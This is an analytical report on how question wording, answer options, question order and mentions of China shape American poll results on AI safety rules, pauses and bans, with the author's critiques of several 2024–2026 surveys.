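The drawbacks in Gallup's two options are not equally off-putting, although including one in each makes the question look balanced. Weaker data security could expose a respondent's own bank details. Most people would not soon notice any harm from slower AI development, and people who already think AI is moving too fast may see it as a benefit. For them, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" is a second reason to choose the rules.

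A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 64% of Gallup's respondents thought AI was moving too fast, as in AP-NORC's later poll, and that all of them chose the rules. The other 36% of the sample would then have split as follows:

80 − 64 = 16 points for rules, 9 for speed and 11 unsure.

On these assumptions, 44% of the people who saw slower development as a real drawback (16 / 36) would still have chosen the rules, compared with 80% of the whole sample. The 44% is a minimum, because support in this group would have to be higher if some of those who thought AI was moving too fast had chosen speed or been unsure. The two polls sampled different people more than a year apart, so these figures don't estimate actual opinion. They do show that a large majority of the 80% could have chosen the rules without giving up anything they wanted.

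The AI Policy Institute's question fits this reading. It mentions no drawback to safety, yet support for safety was slightly lower (76% to 12%) than support for the rules in Gallup's question (80% to 9%), which mentions slower AI development. When Pew added thousands of casualties to its question about invading Iraq, support for the war fell by 25 points. Slower AI development seems to deter people much less, although the two AI polls differ in too many other ways to settle the matter.

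People may hesitate when a question mentions a drawback of safety rules. In the Gallup survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, while 80% chose to maintain the rules in the trade-off item. The 11% who were unsure about the trade-off could account for most of that 17-point gap. The 9% who chose speed may mostly have wanted fewer rules rather than none.

All these downsides are vague. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a month or of ten years. The Harris poll mentioned breakthroughs, which is slightly more concrete, but people had to imagine what those would be. None of the trade-off items in the table quantifies the delay or the harm that the rules would prevent.

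The polls also differ in who would act. Gallup asked about the government and Harris about companies, while the AI Policy Institute asked respondents about their own priorities. This could matter because 67% of people in Pew's survey distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies, according to The Next Web. Most of Gallup's respondents still wanted the government to keep the rules, perhaps because they thought poorly enforced rules were better than none.

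Question order may also have tilted the AI Policy Institute's result. The question came straight after two about whether people approved of Trump, first as president and then on AI policy. On AI policy, 19% approved and 52% disapproved, and some of those who disapproved may have chosen the priority they thought Trump did not share. The same effect would push Republicans towards the priority they thought he did share, but it doesn't seem to have influenced them much. Among Republicans, 73% chose safety, and 42% said in the next question that Trump put innovation first. These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of Republicans chose safety while believing that Trump's priority was innovation.

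### The missing middle

The Harris results add up to 100% without an "unsure" group, which is probably one reason 23% chose speed, compared with 9% in Gallup's poll. If Gallup's unsure respondents had been forced to choose and all had picked speed, its share would have reached 20%, which would account for 11 of the 14 points between the polls. An even split would account for only 5 or 6. The wording could explain the rest, because the fast option in the Harris poll promised quicker breakthroughs, and "mistakes" sound less alarming than weaker security rules.

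The three trade-off polls look alike until the unsure respondents are left out:

| Poll | Share choosing safety, rules or slowness | The same share without "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 80% | 90% |
| AI Policy Institute | 76% | 86% |
| Harris | 77% | 77% |

Neither column is more correct, but Gallup's 80% and Harris's 77% come from questions with different answer options. The Harris result also varies more by age than the overall figure suggests. AURN News reports that 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to go slowly, compared with 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z.

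None of the three trade-off items lets people say that the present balance between safety and speed is about right, or that the government should pursue both equally. Being "unsure" is different from holding either of these middle positions. In AP-NORC's poll, 27% said that the pace of AI was about right. People like this would probably choose to maintain the rules in Gallup's question, since that option is closest to no change. Neither option in the AI Policy Institute's question represents no change, so it is harder to guess which they would choose.

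### Two rewrites of the Gallup question

Small changes could make Gallup's question favour either side. The first invented version below favours the rules:

> Which is closer to your view? The government should keep the rules that protect people's safety and personal data from AI, even if some new AI products come out a few months later. Or: the government should let AI companies move as fast as they can, even if that means scrapping rules that protect people's safety and personal data.

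The second favours speed:

> Which is closer to your view: the government should add new restrictions on AI development, even if new medical treatments arrive five years later, or the government should keep today's rules and let AI development move quickly, even if some risks remain?

The directions in the next table are relative to Gallup's original wording. They are predictions from research on other subjects, not findings about AI.

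| Feature | Rules version | Speed version | Reason for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is already in place | The safety rules, as in the original. No change predicted | The policy that allows speed. More people choose speed | People tend to prefer the status quo |
| Cost of choosing rules | Products a few months late. More people choose rules | Treatments five years late. More people choose speed | The casualty clause in Pew's Iraq question reduced support |
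| Cost of choosing speed | "Scrapping" rules. More people choose rules | "Some risks remain". More people choose speed | People are reluctant to endorse strong words such as "forbid" |
| What the rules protect | People and their personal data. More people choose rules | Not stated. More people choose speed | People answer from the considerations that a question brings to mind |

The prediction about medical treatments is probably the most likely to hold, because the delay is long and people can picture what they would lose. The prediction about leaving out data security is weaker, because some people might assume that any restriction on AI would protect their data, and removing the words would then change little. The HarrisX experiment is another reason for caution, since a hostile description of the European privacy law raised support for the law.

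The speed version should move the results further than the rules version would. In Gallup's question, 80% already chose the rules, so support for them could rise by at most 20 points, and 9 of those points are people who chose speed. Support could fall by much more. The existing polls don't show whether it would fall far enough to give speed a majority, because none of them attached a large and specific loss to the safer option.

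Testing each version on a random half of a sample would show how much the wording can change the result in total, but not which difference in wording was responsible. The speed version also changes the policy from keeping rules to adding them. A person could reasonably support the first and oppose the second, so part of any difference in results would reflect real opinions about two different proposals.

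### Where the polls agree

The most consistent result is that few people want AI to go faster. In AP-NORC's poll, 8% said AI was developing too slowly, close to the 9% who chose speed in Gallup's and the 12% who chose innovation in the AI Policy Institute's. Pew's figure was 2%. The main exception is the Harris poll, at 23%, but even there the fast option lost by more than three to one. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar split, about eight in ten to two in ten, in a December 2025 Fox News poll, even though that poll gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason for speed.

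Majorities of both parties also take the cautious side in each of the polls with published party results. How far apart the parties are depends on the question:

| Cautious answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the rules (Gallup, 2025) | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| Prioritise safety (AI Policy Institute, September 2026) | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

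One possible explanation is that answering "too fast" meant criticising the pace of AI development, which a Republican president was defending in September 2026. Republicans who agreed with Trump could tell AP-NORC that the pace was about right. The other two polls didn't offer that answer, and a Republican who was happy with the pace could choose safety without criticising anyone. The samples also differ, but a change in opinion is unlikely to explain the difference between the AI Policy Institute and AP-NORC results, because those polls were less than two weeks apart.

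Answers to the trade-off items also seem to reflect people's broader views of AI. In Gallup's survey, 56% of those who chose speed trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 30% of those who chose the rules. If wording alone had produced the answers, the two groups should have trusted AI about equally.

The polls are much less informative about how strict a policy people want. Support for a rule depends partly on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026), 78% chose mandatory standards over no regulation, but 66% chose them over a ban on more powerful systems. In Gallup's poll, 80% would keep rules, but the question did not specify which rules or how much people would have to give up to keep them. The 64% in AP-NORC's poll who think AI is developing too fast may want anything from slightly longer testing to a complete halt.

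## What changes when a question mentions China?

A 2024 survey asked the same people about limits on AI before and after mentioning China. Support for limits fell sharply but still exceeded opposition. Results from other polls that mention China or falling behind range from majority support for strict rules to divided opinion. Almost none of this evidence comes from experiments, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to mentioning China rather than to other differences between the questions.

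### Cold War precedents

In the 1970s Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether the United States should send troops if a situation like Vietnam developed in another part of the world. For a random part of the sample, they added a phrase about stopping a Communist takeover, and more of those people supported sending troops. Those people had been told a purpose for the troops, one that many Americans of the time thought worth fighting for, while people who heard the shorter question had to imagine a purpose for themselves.

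A question can also present the same threat as a consequence of a policy. *War, Public Opinion, and the Use of Opinion Polls*, a post on the blog Harry's Place, lists results from private polls on leaving Vietnam that the Nixon White House ran in April 1971. Some 62% favoured a bill requiring the president to withdraw all troops by the end of the year. Only 39% favoured withdrawal "even if it meant defeat", and 27% favoured it even if it meant a Communist takeover of South Vietnam. Support was thus 23 points lower when the question mentioned defeat, and another 12 points lower when it mentioned a Communist takeover, although the two outcomes would have been hard to tell apart in practice. An AI question with the clause "even if China takes the lead" has the same structure.

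But mentioning a rival doesn't always make people tougher. In the 1948 experiment on foreign reporters, Americans were more willing to let Communist reporters in if they were first asked whether Russia should admit American ones. Schuman and Presser later repeated the experiment with a similar result, according to Effortmark. Martin (2006), in *Survey Questionnaire Construction*, explains that the question about American reporters made people think about fairness, and many then felt bound to treat both countries alike. Asking first whether China should slow down in return for an American slowdown might have a similar effect in an AI poll.

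Martin also reports that people's answers consistently move towards an argument included in the question. One of Schuman and Presser's experiments asked about a law that would make people turn down their heating in a fuel shortage. Adding "or do you oppose such a law" makes little difference to questions of this kind, but adding the reason "because it would be too difficult to enforce" increases opposition. A question that says "China will overtake us" similarly gives people an argument against AI rules.

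Polls on tariffs provide a more recent parallel. FlowingData's *Survey answers and framing the question* summarises a New York Times analysis in which fewer than half of respondents approved of tariffs in general, while approval was higher in polls that mentioned China. But a tariff on Chinese goods is also a narrower policy than a general tariff, so some people could sensibly support one and not the other.

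### Asking the same people twice

The most direct evidence on AI comes from America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). The project worked with the polling firm McLaughlin & Associates and with Gingrich360, the company of the former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. They surveyed 2,000 registered voters online on 11–14 May 2024. The report presents four questions in this order:

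| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do you prefer policies that allow Americans to develop AI "as quickly as possible" or that "put limits on its development"? | Limits 66%, quickly 19%, don't know 15% |
| China and its Communist Party could take the world lead in AI if the United States slows down. Which is the greater risk to Americans' safety: rapid AI development at home, or China becoming the leader? | China 43%, rapid development 36%, don't know 22% |
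| How much trust do you have in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI? | None 74%, some 14%, a great deal 4%, don't know 9% |
| "Now," do you prefer policies that allow quick development or that put limits on it? | Limits 50%, quickly 33%, don't know 17% |

Net support for limits, measured against quick development, fell by 30 points:

first answer: 66 − 19 = 47 points; second answer: 50 − 33 = 17 points.

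The net figure makes the change look larger than it is, because each person who switches from limits to speed counts twice, once as a loss for limits and once as a gain for speed. Support for limits fell 16 points, while support for speed rose 14 and "don't know" rose 2.

The report says that 14% of Americans changed their opinion in favour of rapid development, but the survey sampled registered voters, and 14 points is only the net change. The totals would be the same if 20% switched to favouring rapid development and 6% switched away from it. The published results can't show how many people switched in each direction.

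The larger problem is that everyone in the survey answered the China questions. Without a control group that skipped them, persuasion can't be separated from a demand effect, in which respondents change their answers to match what they think the researchers want. Some respondents probably did become more worried about China and change their minds. Others may have noticed that the survey had raised China twice and was now repeating an earlier question, and concluded that the researchers expected a new answer. In ordinary conversation, people rarely repeat a question unless they think the answer might have changed, and Martin notes that respondents carry assumptions like this into surveys. The word "now" would have encouraged this assumption.

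Respondents' desire to be consistent with their earlier answers could have affected the result in either direction. Someone who had just called China the greater risk might have felt obliged to choose speed, while someone who remembered choosing limits a minute earlier might have been reluctant to switch. That reluctance would make the survey understate the effect of mentioning China. Random guessing is a less likely explanation for the fall, since people who guess both times switch in both directions and their switches mostly cancel out.

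A control group that answered two unrelated questions before the repeated question would show how much of the change came from repetition alone. Researchers could also ask a random half of the sample the China questions first, then compare the two halves' first answers about limits. Even then, people who had just answered two questions about China might guess the survey's purpose, so the experiment would measure the effect of the China questions without proving that they had persuaded anyone.

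The China questions also presented only one side. The first included the claim that slowing down could give China the lead, but none mentioned the risks of developing AI as quickly as possible. The trust question may have separately affected later answers, because a person who has just said that China would break an agreement is likely to think only Americans would obey limits. AAPOR, the professional association of American pollsters, warns against giving information on only one side of an issue and against ordering questions so that they lead respondents to a conclusion.

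Some groups moved much more than others. In the table, a positive figure means that more people chose limits than speed.

| Group | Say China leading is the greater risk | Net support for limits, first answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43% | 47 | 17 | −30 |
| Republicans | 47% | 47 | 15 | −32 |
| Independents | 45% | 53 | 25 | −28 |
| Democrats | 37% | 40 | 14 | −26 |
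| Baby boomers and older | 49% | 59 | 22 | −37 |
| Generation X | 44% | 49 | 10 | −39 |
| Millennials | 41% | 35 | 17 | −18 |
| Generation Z | 23% | 21 | 18 | −3 |

Generation Z was by far the least likely to see China as the greater risk, and its answers barely changed, as we would expect if worry about China caused the shift. Repetition alone doesn't explain this well, because repeating a question should affect young people too. But inattention could also explain why Generation Z's answers barely changed. About 16% of the group claimed a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party, compared with 1% of baby boomers. Some may have meant it, but others may have been clicking through the survey without reading, in which case the China questions had little chance to affect them.

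America's New Majority Project concluded in its summary that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions" on AI development, but that rapid development remained a minority position. The data support the second point better than the first. Limits led by 17 points even after two questions that favoured speed.

### What experiments can add

There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that asked random groups the same AI policy question with and without a mention of China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between policy packages whose features vary at random, in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Americans, like people in China, Germany and the United Kingdom, preferred to give authority to governments rather than companies. This finding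 concerns the form of regulation and does not show whether rivalry with China changes how much regulation people want.

The nearest experiment on rivalry is much older. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov in June 2018, having registered their analysis plan in advance. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race and spending billions on systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

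- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The article on the risks of an arms race argued that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "common humanity" article made the same argument about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

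Respondents then said whether they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

Neither the nationalist article nor the one quoting Hawking had a detectable effect on either answer. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a web chapter of the report, puts the reduction at "27%", but the report's summary says the information "slightly decreases" support. A fall of 27 percentage points would be large for this field, so the figure may be a shift of about a quarter of a point on the agreement scale. Either way, it doesn't show that 27% of people changed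 sides.

The nationalist article's failure doesn't show that appeals to rivalry don't work, because the control group had also just read about China and an arms race. The article added only an argument for winning that race. If the first mention of China produces most of the effect, the article would have had little left to add. We therefore can't infer from this experiment what would happen if a pollster added China to a question that had not mentioned it.

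The one effect that did appear also needs to be replicated. The Musk and Hawking articles both warned of a catastrophic war, but only one of them changed people's answers. The difference could be due to the person quoted, the appeal to humanity as a whole that only the Hawking article made, or chance. Testing three articles on two statements gave six chances to find an effect. Even if none of the articles had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 95% threshold would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

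Agreement with one statement was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (the correlation was −0.05), and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. Zhang and Dafoe infer that many people don't see the two policies as alternatives. But acquiescence could produce the same pattern by leading people to agree with both statements.

Older experiments also raise the question of whether mentioning China persuades people at all. In *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, Rasinski (1988) analysed three years of split-ballot experiments in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. In 1985, about two-thirds of men and women said the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but only 18% of men and 22% of women said so about "welfare". Rasinski argued that new wording usually changes what people think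 the question is about rather than their opinions. He also found that the effects were not confined to less educated people.

On this view, the voters who moved from limits to speed in 2024 may have held the same opinions throughout. At first they were thinking about AI companies, and after the China questions they were also thinking about a foreign government. Both answers could be sincere, whereas with a demand effect the second answer would reflect what people thought the pollster wanted.

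### Polls from 2024 to 2026

In late June 2024, a month after the New Majority survey, a group on the other side of the debate, the AI Policy Institute, polled 1,040 Americans about the race with China. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". The question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. This gave people worried about China a good reason to choose caution, whereas the New Majority survey had given them a good reason to choose speed by attaching the foreign threat to slowing down.

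Another question in the institute's poll named China directly. Half of voters thought the United States should use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and tough testing, so that no country could build a powerful AI system. Only 23% preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. In the New Majority survey's repeated question, 50% also chose the cautious option, but support for speed was 10 points higher. The matching 50% is partly a coincidence, because the institute's cautious option also included the United States keeping everyone else from building such a system. Someone who wanted American dominance could have chosen it for that reason.

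Two later questions come from Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients. Swartz, the firm's head of product, describes both:

| | March 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,299 registered voters | 2,702 registered voters |
| What stricter AI rules might cost | American companies become less competitive globally | The United States cedes its lead in AI to China |
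| Overall result | Majority for stricter rules | Majority for stricter rules |
| Party pattern | Majorities in every party group | More Republicans for regulation than against it, but a clear gap between the parties |

The second downside sounds worse than the first. Being "less competitive" is a matter of degree and affects companies, while ceding the lead to a named rival is a loss for the whole country. The second wording also assumes that the United States has a lead, which most Americans don't believe. A majority still supported stricter rules both times, so the harsher wording did not reverse the result. It could have reduced the majority, though, and any growth in concern about AI over the year could have hidden that effect.

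Most voters in the March 2025 survey also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow down China's AI development. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and an American lead, but choose safety when they have to pick one. The results fit that conclusion if "safety" means stricter rules of some unspecified kind.

The Politico Poll of September 2026 found much less agreement. According to the passage Goddard quotes, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead over other countries, including China.

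Complacency about AI doesn't seem to explain the split. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of the same month, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. If the Politico Poll's "split" means that about half accepted a slowdown, then at least 13% of the sample (63 − 50) thought AI might destroy humanity but did not accept a slowdown that risked falling behind. Some of these people may believe that China would build the dangerous systems anyway. Others may think the danger is possible but very unlikely.

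### A split or a majority?

Neither Goddard nor Swartz gives percentages for these questions, so the Politico and Change Research results may be closer than they sound, perhaps only a few points apart. If 51% chose caution, 42% chose the race and the rest were unsure, one writer could call the result a majority for caution and another could call it a split.

If there is a large gap, the most likely reason is that the polls asked about different policies. Change Research asked about stricter rules, and the Politico Poll asked about slowing down. Rules don't have to slow development, and someone who likes safety testing may doubt that it would make America lose the lead, even if the question says it would. That risk is harder to dismiss with a slowdown, because a country falls behind by going slower than its rival. Most of Gallup's respondents accepted slower development for the sake of existing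 rules, but that question didn't mention a rival.

The Politico Poll linked slowing down to the risk of human extinction, which should have the opposite effect and make caution more attractive than a general preference for strict rules. But 37% of respondents did not say that this risk was a real possibility, and they may have seen little point in giving anything up to reduce it. People can support ordinary rules on AI for many other reasons, such as protecting children or personal data.

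The answer format could also matter. Change Research made voters choose between the two goals. Asking whether a loss is "acceptable" is different because a person could prefer caution to speed and still find a loss that might result from caution unacceptable.

Five months also passed between the two polls, and the argument about China became more prominent. Ortutay and Sanders report that by September Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown because of concern that China would gain an advantage. Some respondents in the Politico Poll may have recognised the president's argument and answered according to what they thought of him.

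In *Trump and AI*, a poll from the same week, 76% chose safety when the question mentioned neither China nor slowing down. The difference from the Politico Poll can't all be attributed to China, because almost everyone can support "safety" in the abstract, and the Politico Poll attached a drawback to it. Mentioning China also doesn't always split opinion. The Fox News poll of December 2025 presented staying ahead of countries like China as a benefit of going fast, and most voters still chose to go slowly. The Politico Poll instead presented falling behind as a drawback of going slowly, and people often react more strongly to a possible loss than to an equal gain.

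### Do Republicans react more strongly?

Republicans might change their answers more when a question mentions China, since Pew Research Center (2026) found that they attach more importance to American leadership in AI. Earlier experiments show that new wording can change one political group's answers and barely change another's. In one of the 1985 tests that Rasinski analysed, 68% of conservatives said the country spent too little on "dealing with drug addiction", but only 44% said so about "drug rehabilitation". Among moderates, the figures were 66% and 64%.

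In the New Majority survey, Republicans and Democrats reacted to the China questions in much the same way. Support for quick development rose afterward by 16 points among Republicans and 12 points among Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. Half of each party still wanted limits. The parties disagreed more about China itself, with 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats having no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement. The size of the shift in opinion varied much more by age than by party.

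A question on trade shows a similar pattern. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, asked 1,000 people in May 2026 about American companies selling technology that could help China's military. The two options were that China's private companies are separate from its military, and that the Chinese Communist Party controls both, so anything that helps one can help the other. Among Republicans, 76% chose the second option, as did 64% of Democrats. The gap between the oldest and youngest generations was wider, at 79% to 58%. Only the second option named the Communist Party, which may have made it more attractive to people who dislike the party, but this effect can't be measured without a second version of the question.

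The evidence for a partisan difference is stronger in 2026. Trump's voters stood out in the Politico Poll, and Change Research found a clear gap between the parties in April. Republicans may be less keen on regulation however a pollster describes it, so that gap doesn't prove that they respond more to the word "China". In *Trump and AI*, which didn't mention China, 18% of Republicans chose innovation, compared with 10% of Democrats.

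Party loyalty may explain part of this. In May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 24% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, according to the New Majority survey's first question. By September 2026, with Trump in office, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose innovation. The two questions differ, and two polls are too few to establish a pattern, but people may be more relaxed about fast AI development when they trust the president overseeing it. A question that mentions China in 2026 also repeats one of Trump's own arguments, so a Republican who chooses speed could be responding to China, to Trump or to both.

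## How does the description of a rule, a pause or a ban change support for it?

In June 2026, 63% of likely voters chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21% chose the same ban when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. The same people answered both questions, and their answers can be consistent because many of them seem to like the safety measures best and no regulation least. Changing the arguments around a proposal has had less effect. In 2023, support for a six-month pause in AI development was about 60% under each of three question wordings.

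### A ban against two alternatives

The June 2026 figures come from the AI Policy Institute, which surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10–11 June. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording of three policies, which the survey offered two at a time:

- **No regulation:** users of AI are responsible for any illegal activity, and companies that build AI face no additional rules.
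- **Guardrails:** companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures against bioweapons and against AI evading human control.
- **Ban:** building systems more powerful than today's is illegal until research proves that they would be safe.

Three later questions paired similar policies for data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. In these questions, the ban meant allowing no new data centers "in your community".

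| Options in the question | More powerful AI systems | Local data centers |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation or guardrails | No regulation 8%, guardrails 78%, not sure 14% | No regulation 6%, guardrails 73%, not sure 20% |
| No regulation or ban | No regulation 17%, ban 63%, not sure 19% | No regulation 21%, ban 57%, not sure 22% |
| Ban or guardrails | Ban 21%, guardrails 66%, not sure 13% | Ban 38%, guardrails 47%, not sure 15% |

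At least 42% of the sample (63 − 21) chose the ban on more powerful AI over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails. Anyone who ranks guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation third would answer this way. The ban's wording barely changed between the two questions, so the difference in its support is a separate effect from the gap between "forbid" and "allow".

About 21% would choose a ban from all three policies, and 63% would choose one if the only alternative were to do nothing, so neither figure alone fairly summarizes support for a ban. If Congress were deadlocked over safety standards, the 63% might be more relevant. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of the unregulated option more than a call for prohibition, which seems right.

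The gap between the parties also depends on which policy is offered against no regulation. Democrats and Republicans were 5 points apart in choosing guardrails over no regulation (82% and 77%), but 17 points apart in choosing the ban over no regulation (73% and 56%). The institute's report calls partisan differences "negligible" and gives 11 points, on export controls, as the widest gap in the study, but the 17-point gap in its own topline is wider.

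### Local data centers

Support for keeping data centers out fell by 19 points when the alternative included guardrails. These guardrails could include safety requirements, transparency rules and job protections such as worker retraining. Some people may have accepted a data center for the jobs, so the 19-point drop doesn't measure how much people value AI safety.

The AI Policy Institute's press release on this result, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, overstates it. The release refers to "majority support" for a data center with guardrails, but 47% is a plurality. It also says that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans "would accept" such a data center. Those figures come from the question in which both options allowed a data center to be built, so respondents who wanted none could only pick the option they disliked less or say they were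 not sure. When keeping the data center out was an option, 44% of Democrats chose it and 44% chose the data center with guardrails. Among Republicans, 29% chose to keep it out and 54% chose the data center with guardrails.

Other pollsters asked about a local data center without mentioning rules for AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 61% of American adults opposed one in June and July 2026, close to the 57% in the institute's question about unregulated data centers. In a Napolitan News Service survey of 1,000 registered voters in early May, 40% opposed one and 49% favoured it. That question first described data centers as facilities that power the high-speed internet people use for remote work, education, telehealth, streaming and smartphones, and did not mention AI, electricity or water.

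The description probably explains part of the difference, though opinion was also changing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition had risen 12 points in four months, and by late September 72% of adults in a Quinnipiac poll were opposed, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

### Did the same people answer every version?

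The AI Policy Institute says it tested several topics in multiple framings "using split-sample experiments", but its published data don't show any. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which break the results down by group, list 1,007 respondents for each of the six questions in the table above. If the institute had split the sample in half, each version would have about 500.

Because the same people answered every question, the 42-point fall in support for the ban can't come from chance differences between two groups. But their earlier answers may have affected later ones. In the topline, the question pairing guardrails with no regulation comes just before the one pairing the ban with no regulation, and the choice between the ban and guardrails comes last. If respondents saw the questions in that order, most had already chosen guardrails once and may have wanted to be consistent. They also knew about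 all three policies by then, so guardrails would have looked like a compromise between two extremes.

Earlier questions could also have affected these answers. Before the first of the three pairs, people had read about cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and a "serious risk" of losing control of AI. A split-ballot experiment could have asked a random half to choose between the ban and no regulation, and the other half to choose between the ban and guardrails. The 42-point gap in support for the ban might have been smaller, but support would almost certainly still have differed, since 42 points is about seven times the gap needed to rule out chance with two groups of 500.

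### Does support survive a change of wording?

The institute's report says that support for federal oversight "persists across question framings", and it lists eight of them. In five, people chose between two approaches. In the other three, they supported or opposed a single proposal after reading an argument from each side.

| Oversight option | Alternative or format | Specific harms in the question | For | Against |
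|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails | No regulation | Bioweapons, AI evading human control | 78% | 8% |
| Safety tests required by a bill in Congress | Support or oppose | Weaponization by bad actors | 71% | 13% |
| More active federal safety review | Helping American companies develop AI quickly | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, threats to infrastructure | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, likened to the review of new drugs | Light-touch oversight | None | 68% | 20% |
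| Required government review | Voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review by executive order | Support or oppose | None | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | None | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for security risks | Support or oppose | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks | 59% | 23% |

The eight questions cover several different policies, but four of them are about some kind of government review before companies release their most advanced models. The results for those four range from 65% to 69%. This is decent evidence that small changes in wording matter little here, although the same people answered all four within minutes and may have tried to be consistent.

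Naming frightening harms doesn't seem to have inflated support much. Support averaged 69% in the four questions that named specific harms and 65% in the four that didn't. Excluding the question about no regulation, which had the weakest alternative, lowers the first average to 66%. But even the questions that didn't name specific harms mentioned safety or risk, and respondents had read about bioweapons in the survey's first AI question before answering them.

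The alternative made more difference. "No regulation" got 8%, while company-led standards got 24% and voluntary review 22%. Few opponents of new AI laws propose that companies face no requirements, so the 78% to 8% result has little bearing on the arguments in Congress. The label "guardrails" may also have raised support, since guardrails on a road protect drivers without slowing them down.

The question that produced the 78% includes no argument against guardrails, such as cost or slower innovation, and no benefit of leaving AI unregulated. This contradicts the institute's statement that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached". The three support-or-oppose questions do include critics' arguments, and support in those was 59% to 71%.

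None of the eight questions mentions China, although one refers to staying ahead of "foreign competitors". A separate question in the survey asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards. It included opponents' argument that agreements could slow progress while adversaries "like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Support was 55% and opposition 26%, the weakest result for any of the eight proposals that people could support or oppose. The opponents' argument also warned of foreign influence over American companies, so the result cannot be attributed to the mention of China alone.

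Oddly, the mildest policy among the eight framings received the least support. Respondents read that the federal government had been working with AI companies to test models before release, with no proposal to require anything. Support was 12 points lower than for a bill that would make testing compulsory. The gap was 16 points among Democrats (56% for the existing testing, 72% for the bill) and 7 among Republicans (65% and 72%). Democrats may have been thinking of the Trump administration when they read about "government safety testing" and of Congress when they read about the bill. That can't be the whole explanation, since 74% of Democrats chose more active federal review in another question.

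The survey's weakest claim is that "the same majority" prefers binding oversight across framings and age groups. Among voters under 35, 44% supported a formal review process, 46% supported compulsory testing, and exactly half preferred required review to voluntary review. But 75% chose guardrails over no regulation. Their support varied by at least 31 points across questions, compared with 19 for the whole sample. Young people may hold weaker opinions on AI rules, or more of them may have answered without reading the questions. The institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks but did not remove them. Only 215 respondents were under 35, so each figure could also be off by about 7 points by chance.

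Polls from other organisations also find large majorities for safety rules, often larger than the institute's. In September, 86% of adults in a Quinnipiac University Poll supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports 89% support for independent review before release, 89% for compulsory disclosure of safety-test results, and 80% for giving the federal government power to block a risky system.

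Verasight's question on disclosure mentioned no drawback. It also seems to have offered no "not sure" option, since 97% chose "strongly support", "support" or "oppose". The same survey asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if an AI model made by Anthropic was safe. Given the option, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. A person can want somebody to check AI systems without knowing who should do it, but the two results suggest that many of the 89% had not thought about how a review would work.

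The AI Policy Institute concedes in its web summary that the size of the majority "depends on the question", which is more accurate than its claim about the same majority. Most Americans support some safety rules under every wording tested so far, but whether the share is closer to 60% or 90% depends on the rule, the alternative offered and the answer options.

### Agreeing with a safety statement

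The institute's highest figures come from three agree-or-disagree questions. Respondents agreed by 86% to 6% that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, by 84% to 7% that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and Congress should address it, and by 82% to 8% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

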